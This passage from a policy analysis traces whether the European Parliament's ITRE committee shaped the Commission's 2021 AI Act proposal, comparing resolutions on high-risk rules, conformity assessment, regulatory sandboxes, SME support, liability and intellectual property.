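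Some members raised concerns beyond which companies should receive the money. Parltrack's *27 Amendments of Dario TAMBURRANO related to 2018/2088(INI)* shows that during work on the 2019 resolution, Tamburrano warned that AI could concentrate wealth and influence in a small minority. He wanted Parliament to reconsider the link between working hours and income. The resolution called for new thinking on labour policy, social security and taxation so that workers would share the gains, but did not mention working hours. Six members of the Left attached a minority position to Calenda's report, arguing that industrial strategy could let society decide democratically what to produce and under what conditions.

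ITRE's texts do not take a single position on data ownership. In 2019 Parliament asked for clearer rules on who owned data, because uncertainty was making companies too cautious. Calenda's report rejected any ownership right based on intellectual property for non-personal data that AI uses or produces. A manufacturer whose machines record temperatures in a customer's factory, for example, could not claim such a right over the readings. Two months later, Beer's text called for a new data regulation that took account of "the legal principle of property rights". She may have meant something narrower than ownership of the data itself, but she did not explain.

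Members also differed on how far a general AI law should go. Fox's resolution favoured sectoral rules, Calenda's report called for one framework for every sector, and Beer tried to combine the two by keeping sectoral law and adding new rules only for high-risk uses that it didn't cover. The change between 2019 and 2020 may be partly due to timing, because the Commission's White Paper of February 2020 had already raised the possibility of rules for high-risk AI. So by the time Calenda and Beer were writing, the practical question was what an AI law should cover.

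## Whether ITRE's views reached the Commission's 2021 proposal

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, six months after Parliament adopted the three resolutions. Some of the proposal resembles what ITRE had asked for. But the Commission had also received more than 1,200 responses to its White Paper, as well as requests from national governments and other parts of Parliament, and many of these addressed the same issues.

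Showing that ITRE influenced the proposal would require an ITRE text that came early enough to affect it. The proposal would also have to cite that text or contain something distinctive from it, with no likelier source for the same idea. This test would miss influence through a private conversation between a member and an official, but published documents allow little more.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
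| 12 February 2019 | Parliament adopts ITRE's resolution on industrial policy for AI |
| 19 February 2020 | The Commission publishes the White Paper |
| 14 October 2020 | Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner, confirms that the Commission intends to legislate on AI |
| 16 October 2020 | ITRE adopts its industrial strategy report |
| 20 October 2020 | Parliament adopts the three AI resolutions |
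| 18 March 2021 | ITRE votes on its opinion for IMCO |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 20 May 2021 | Parliament adopts IMCO's resolution |

IMCO's resolution came too late to have influenced the proposal. ITRE's industrial strategy report was early enough, but by the time it called for a legal framework, the Commission had already decided to propose one. According to Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high risk artificial intelligence systems*, Reynders announced the plan at an online seminar two days before ITRE voted. He also mentioned the White Paper's idea of requiring a test or documentation before an AI product goes on sale.

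### What the Commission credited to Parliament

In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which introduces the proposal, the European Commission said it was responding to "explicit requests" from Parliament and from the European Council, where national leaders meet. It described the ethics resolution in some detail and noted that Parliament had attached a draft regulation. It listed the liability and intellectual property resolutions without discussing them, and called the second a resolution on copyright.

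In the memorandum, the Commission also answered Parliament's request under Article 225. It said that the proposal took account of the ethics resolution while respecting proportionality and subsidiarity (the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves). The Commission therefore proposed a law on AI, but its text was different from the one Parliament had drafted.

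The memorandum's paragraph on Parliament's work starts in October 2020, so it leaves out ITRE's 2019 resolution. The Commission did cite that resolution in its *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), the study of costs and benefits that it published with the proposal. The one-sentence citation gives only the resolution's year and title and does not name ITRE. In the same passage, the Commission explained what the ethics resolution asked for and promised more details in a later chapter.

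The citation shows that Commission staff knew the 2019 resolution existed, but not that they used it. Parliament's own researchers do not seem to have considered it very important either. Their briefing on the proposal, *Artificial intelligence act*, moves straight from a 2017 resolution on robotics to the resolutions of 2020 and 2021 when describing Parliament's starting position.

The Commission also had its own evidence on industry, which came from consultants and surveys. Like ITRE in 2019, it thought that Europe was falling behind. It cited McKinsey's finding that Europe had only 3 of the world's top 25 AI clusters, and an Ipsos survey of 9,640 companies in which 13% used AI to optimise processes or equipment.

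### One law for all sectors

The European Commission compared several options in the impact assessment:

- a voluntary label for trustworthy AI
- separate rules for individual sectors
- one law with binding requirements for high-risk AI
- the same law, with voluntary codes of conduct for other AI
- one law with binding requirements for all AI

Separate rules for individual sectors were closest to what ITRE preferred in its 2019 resolution, but the Commission chose one law for high-risk AI, with voluntary codes for the rest. It argued that existing rules did not deal with problems specific to AI, such as systems whose decisions are hard to explain, and that they applied inconsistently to the companies involved in making and using a system. It also worried that member states would pass conflicting laws.

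The Commission thought regulation could also help the market. Forecasts for the EU's AI market in 2025 ranged from €32 billion to €66 billion, but the Commission warned that these might be too optimistic without regulation, because the public could turn against AI. It gave the example of facial recognition, where a forecaster in March 2020 predicted growth of 14.5% a year. By June, IBM had stopped selling the technology after claims that it was discriminatory.

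Calenda's industrial strategy report supported a general law in a single paragraph, but the earlier White Paper and the much more detailed ethics resolution are both more likely sources for the Commission's proposal. The Commission rejected the more distinctive position that ITRE took in 2019.

### High-risk systems

Under the proposal, an AI system could be high-risk in two ways. It could be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needed an outside check under certain EU product laws, as many medical devices do. Or its use could be on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment, policing and essential services such as credit.

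The White Paper had suggested a different method, which generally required both the sector and the use to be risky but made exceptions for uses such as recruitment. JURI kept the double requirement in its ethics report. The Commission then dropped the requirement, although it said it had taken the ethics resolution into account.

Nicola Beer's text for ITRE, which put existing sectoral rules first, is closer to the proposal on this point. Under the proposal, an automatic braking system would stay under vehicle safety law, a program that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, and a program that recommends music would face no new requirements. Beer's procedure would probably have led to the same results.

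But the Commission could have taken this design from existing product law. As it explained in the impact assessment, the EU regulates transport through detailed technical laws, while more than 20 other sectors, including toys and medical devices, follow a common system of general requirements and checks. The proposal used that system for AI and left vehicles mostly to their own laws. The European Council had also called for a clear definition of high-risk AI at its meeting of 1 and 2 October 2020, over two months before Beer tabled her amendments.

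### Conformity assessment

A conformity assessment is a check that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. The White Paper suggested one for high-risk AI, and JURI wanted national authorities to carry it out.

The Commission kept the assessment but let many companies do it themselves. Outside bodies would check AI in products that already required an outside check, while providers of most other high-risk systems would assess their own systems and register them in an EU database. A company selling recruitment software, for example, could assess its own program.

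This was lighter than JURI's version, and much lighter than the system Parliament considered in ITRE's 2019 resolution, in which a European agency could have rejected very sensitive uses of algorithms. The Commission instead proposed a European AI Board, mainly to help national authorities cooperate. Many ITRE members may have liked the lighter checks, but the self-assessment rule has no clear parallel in the committee's own proposals.

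The codes of conduct for AI that was not high-risk do resemble the "soft regulation" that Beer preferred. But the Commission didn't need ITRE to suggest voluntary rules. Companies and other organisations had already written many such codes, and the Commission's own expert group had published ethics guidelines in 2019. More than 350 organisations had tested a checklist based on those guidelines.

### Sandboxes and small companies

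Regulatory sandboxes are the best case for ITRE's influence. Parliament called for sandboxes specifically for AI in its 2019 resolution. The Commission knew about the resolution and included sandboxes in Article 53 of its proposal more than two years later.

However, the Commission gave other reasons for including regulatory sandboxes. In *Regulatory sandboxes in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Ivanova (2021), a Commission legal and policy officer, cited conclusions by the Council, which represents national governments, and strong support in the public consultation. She also said that successful sandboxes in finance, data protection and energy had inspired the idea. The European Commission's October presentation, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), also cited the Council's conclusions, which date from 2020 and refer explicitly to AI.

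Slides don't give a complete history of a decision, and officials presenting to national governments have an obvious reason to mention the Council. But sandboxes were already operating in three other fields, so the Commission had several likelier sources for the idea than one request in ITRE's long resolution. Parliament also recommended sandboxes in the liability resolution, so even if the idea came from Parliament, it might not have come from ITRE.

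Article 53 was fairly cautious. It let member states set up sandboxes without requiring them to, and companies taking part would still be liable for harm to others. Beer had wanted sandboxes to allow research even in potentially high-risk cases. The proposal allowed high-risk systems into sandboxes, but under supervision, and authorities would have to suspend testing if they found a significant risk that the company could not reduce.

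Article 55 would give small companies priority access to sandboxes, advice from national authorities and lower fees for conformity assessments. The lower fees would help only companies that needed an outside assessor, so the recruitment software company in the example above would save nothing.

The proposal limited this help to micro and small enterprises, those with fewer than 50 employees. This excluded medium-sized companies, which ITRE and JURI normally included when they asked for help for SMEs. The proposal also left out Beer's demand that the EU relieve SMEs of "twice as much" administrative burden.

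All the possible sources had asked for some form of help for small companies. The White Paper suggested a support structure to limit their burden, and JURI's draft regulation required authorities to give them guidance. The Commission's general guidelines already called for impact assessments to test the effects on SMEs, so the inclusion of that test in this one does not show that the Commission was responding to ITRE's requests for such studies.

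### Liability and intellectual property

The Commission left liability out of the AI Act. In the impact assessment, it planned three sets of measures: the AI Act, changes to product safety laws, and liability rules due between late 2021 and early 2022. It wanted to define AI and high-risk systems first, then take those definitions into account when deciding who should pay for harm.

The liability options the Commission was studying look very much like those in Parliament's resolution. They included strict liability for operators, possibly with compulsory insurance for systems with a particular risk profile, and changes to the burden of proof for other AI. But for details, the Commission referred readers to its own report of February 2020 and an earlier expert report, both of which came before Parliament's resolution. The resemblance therefore does not prove much about JURI's influence either.

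The case that ITRE influenced the Commission is even weaker on liability. ITRE's 2019 resolution only complained about the Commission's delay, and the Commission was now planning to delay further.

The proposal also contained no new rules on patents, copyright or the ownership of AI-generated work. Its provisions on intellectual property mostly required authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information when they inspected AI systems. It left out Calenda's position that nobody should have an intellectual property right over non-personal data.

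### ITRE's possible routes to the Commission

ITRE gave no opinion on the October 2020 resolutions, so it could not have influenced the proposal that way. Its 2019 resolution could still have reached the Commission indirectly, because the European Parliament (2021) cited it in the ethics resolution, which the Commission said it took into account.

An idea could have reached the proposal by that route, but the best candidate is sandboxes, and the Commission gave other sources for those. Most of the 2019 resolution's more unusual positions were not adopted. The Commission chose a comprehensive law despite the resolution's warning against one, and it did not create an agency to approve sensitive uses. The 2019 resolution came early enough to have influenced the proposal, and it is cited, but other sources are more likely.

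ITRE voted on its opinion in March 2021, about five weeks before the Commission published its proposal. By then, the Commission had almost finished its preparations. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, had rejected an earlier version of the impact assessment in December 2020. The Board's second opinion, *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence*, came in March 2021 and was positive.

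The March opinion's influence on the proposal is hard to rule out on the basis of its date alone. Allen & Overy's *A proposal for the Regulation of AI offers the first structured approach* (2021) noted that the published text differed substantially from a draft leaked the week before. The leaked draft may have been older than that, so the changes were not necessarily all made in the last week.

The Commission could also have seen Beer's ideas earlier, since her amendments date from December 2020. In the impact assessment, its staff cited draft reports on AI in criminal law and in education that Parliament had not yet adopted, so they did read unfinished work. But their list of Parliament's work on AI omits both ITRE's opinion and the IMCO report it was meant for. Without a citation, the case for Beer's influence rests on similarities that existing product law explains better.

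### What happened after the proposal

ITRE gave an opinion on the AI Act itself, which the European Parliament (2023) attached to its report on the proposal. The opinion gave ITRE a formal role in amending the law, but it came too late to affect the Commission's proposal.

The AI Act that the EU adopted in June 2024 had stronger rules on sandboxes than the 2021 proposal. It required each member state to have at least one, alone or with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, as shown in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes*.

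The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to simplify how the AI Act would work, as part of a wider programme to improve competitiveness and reduce the regulatory burden. These aims are quite close to what Beer had wanted in 2021, although by 2025 many governments and companies were asking for the same thing. A more recent version of the article, ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, gives a sandbox deadline of 2 August 2027, so member states appear to have gained an extra year.

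Parliament's liability resolution had less success. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in 2025, left out strict liability for operators and compulsory insurance. The directive would mainly have helped victims get evidence and prove fault.

The EU revised the Product Liability Directive in 2024. The new version explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. This settles the question about digital products that Parliament raised in its liability resolution. But the directive places strict liability for defective products mainly on manufacturers. A company that operates a high-risk AI system it neither made nor substantially modified would not normally be liable under the directive, so a victim would have to claim against it under national law.
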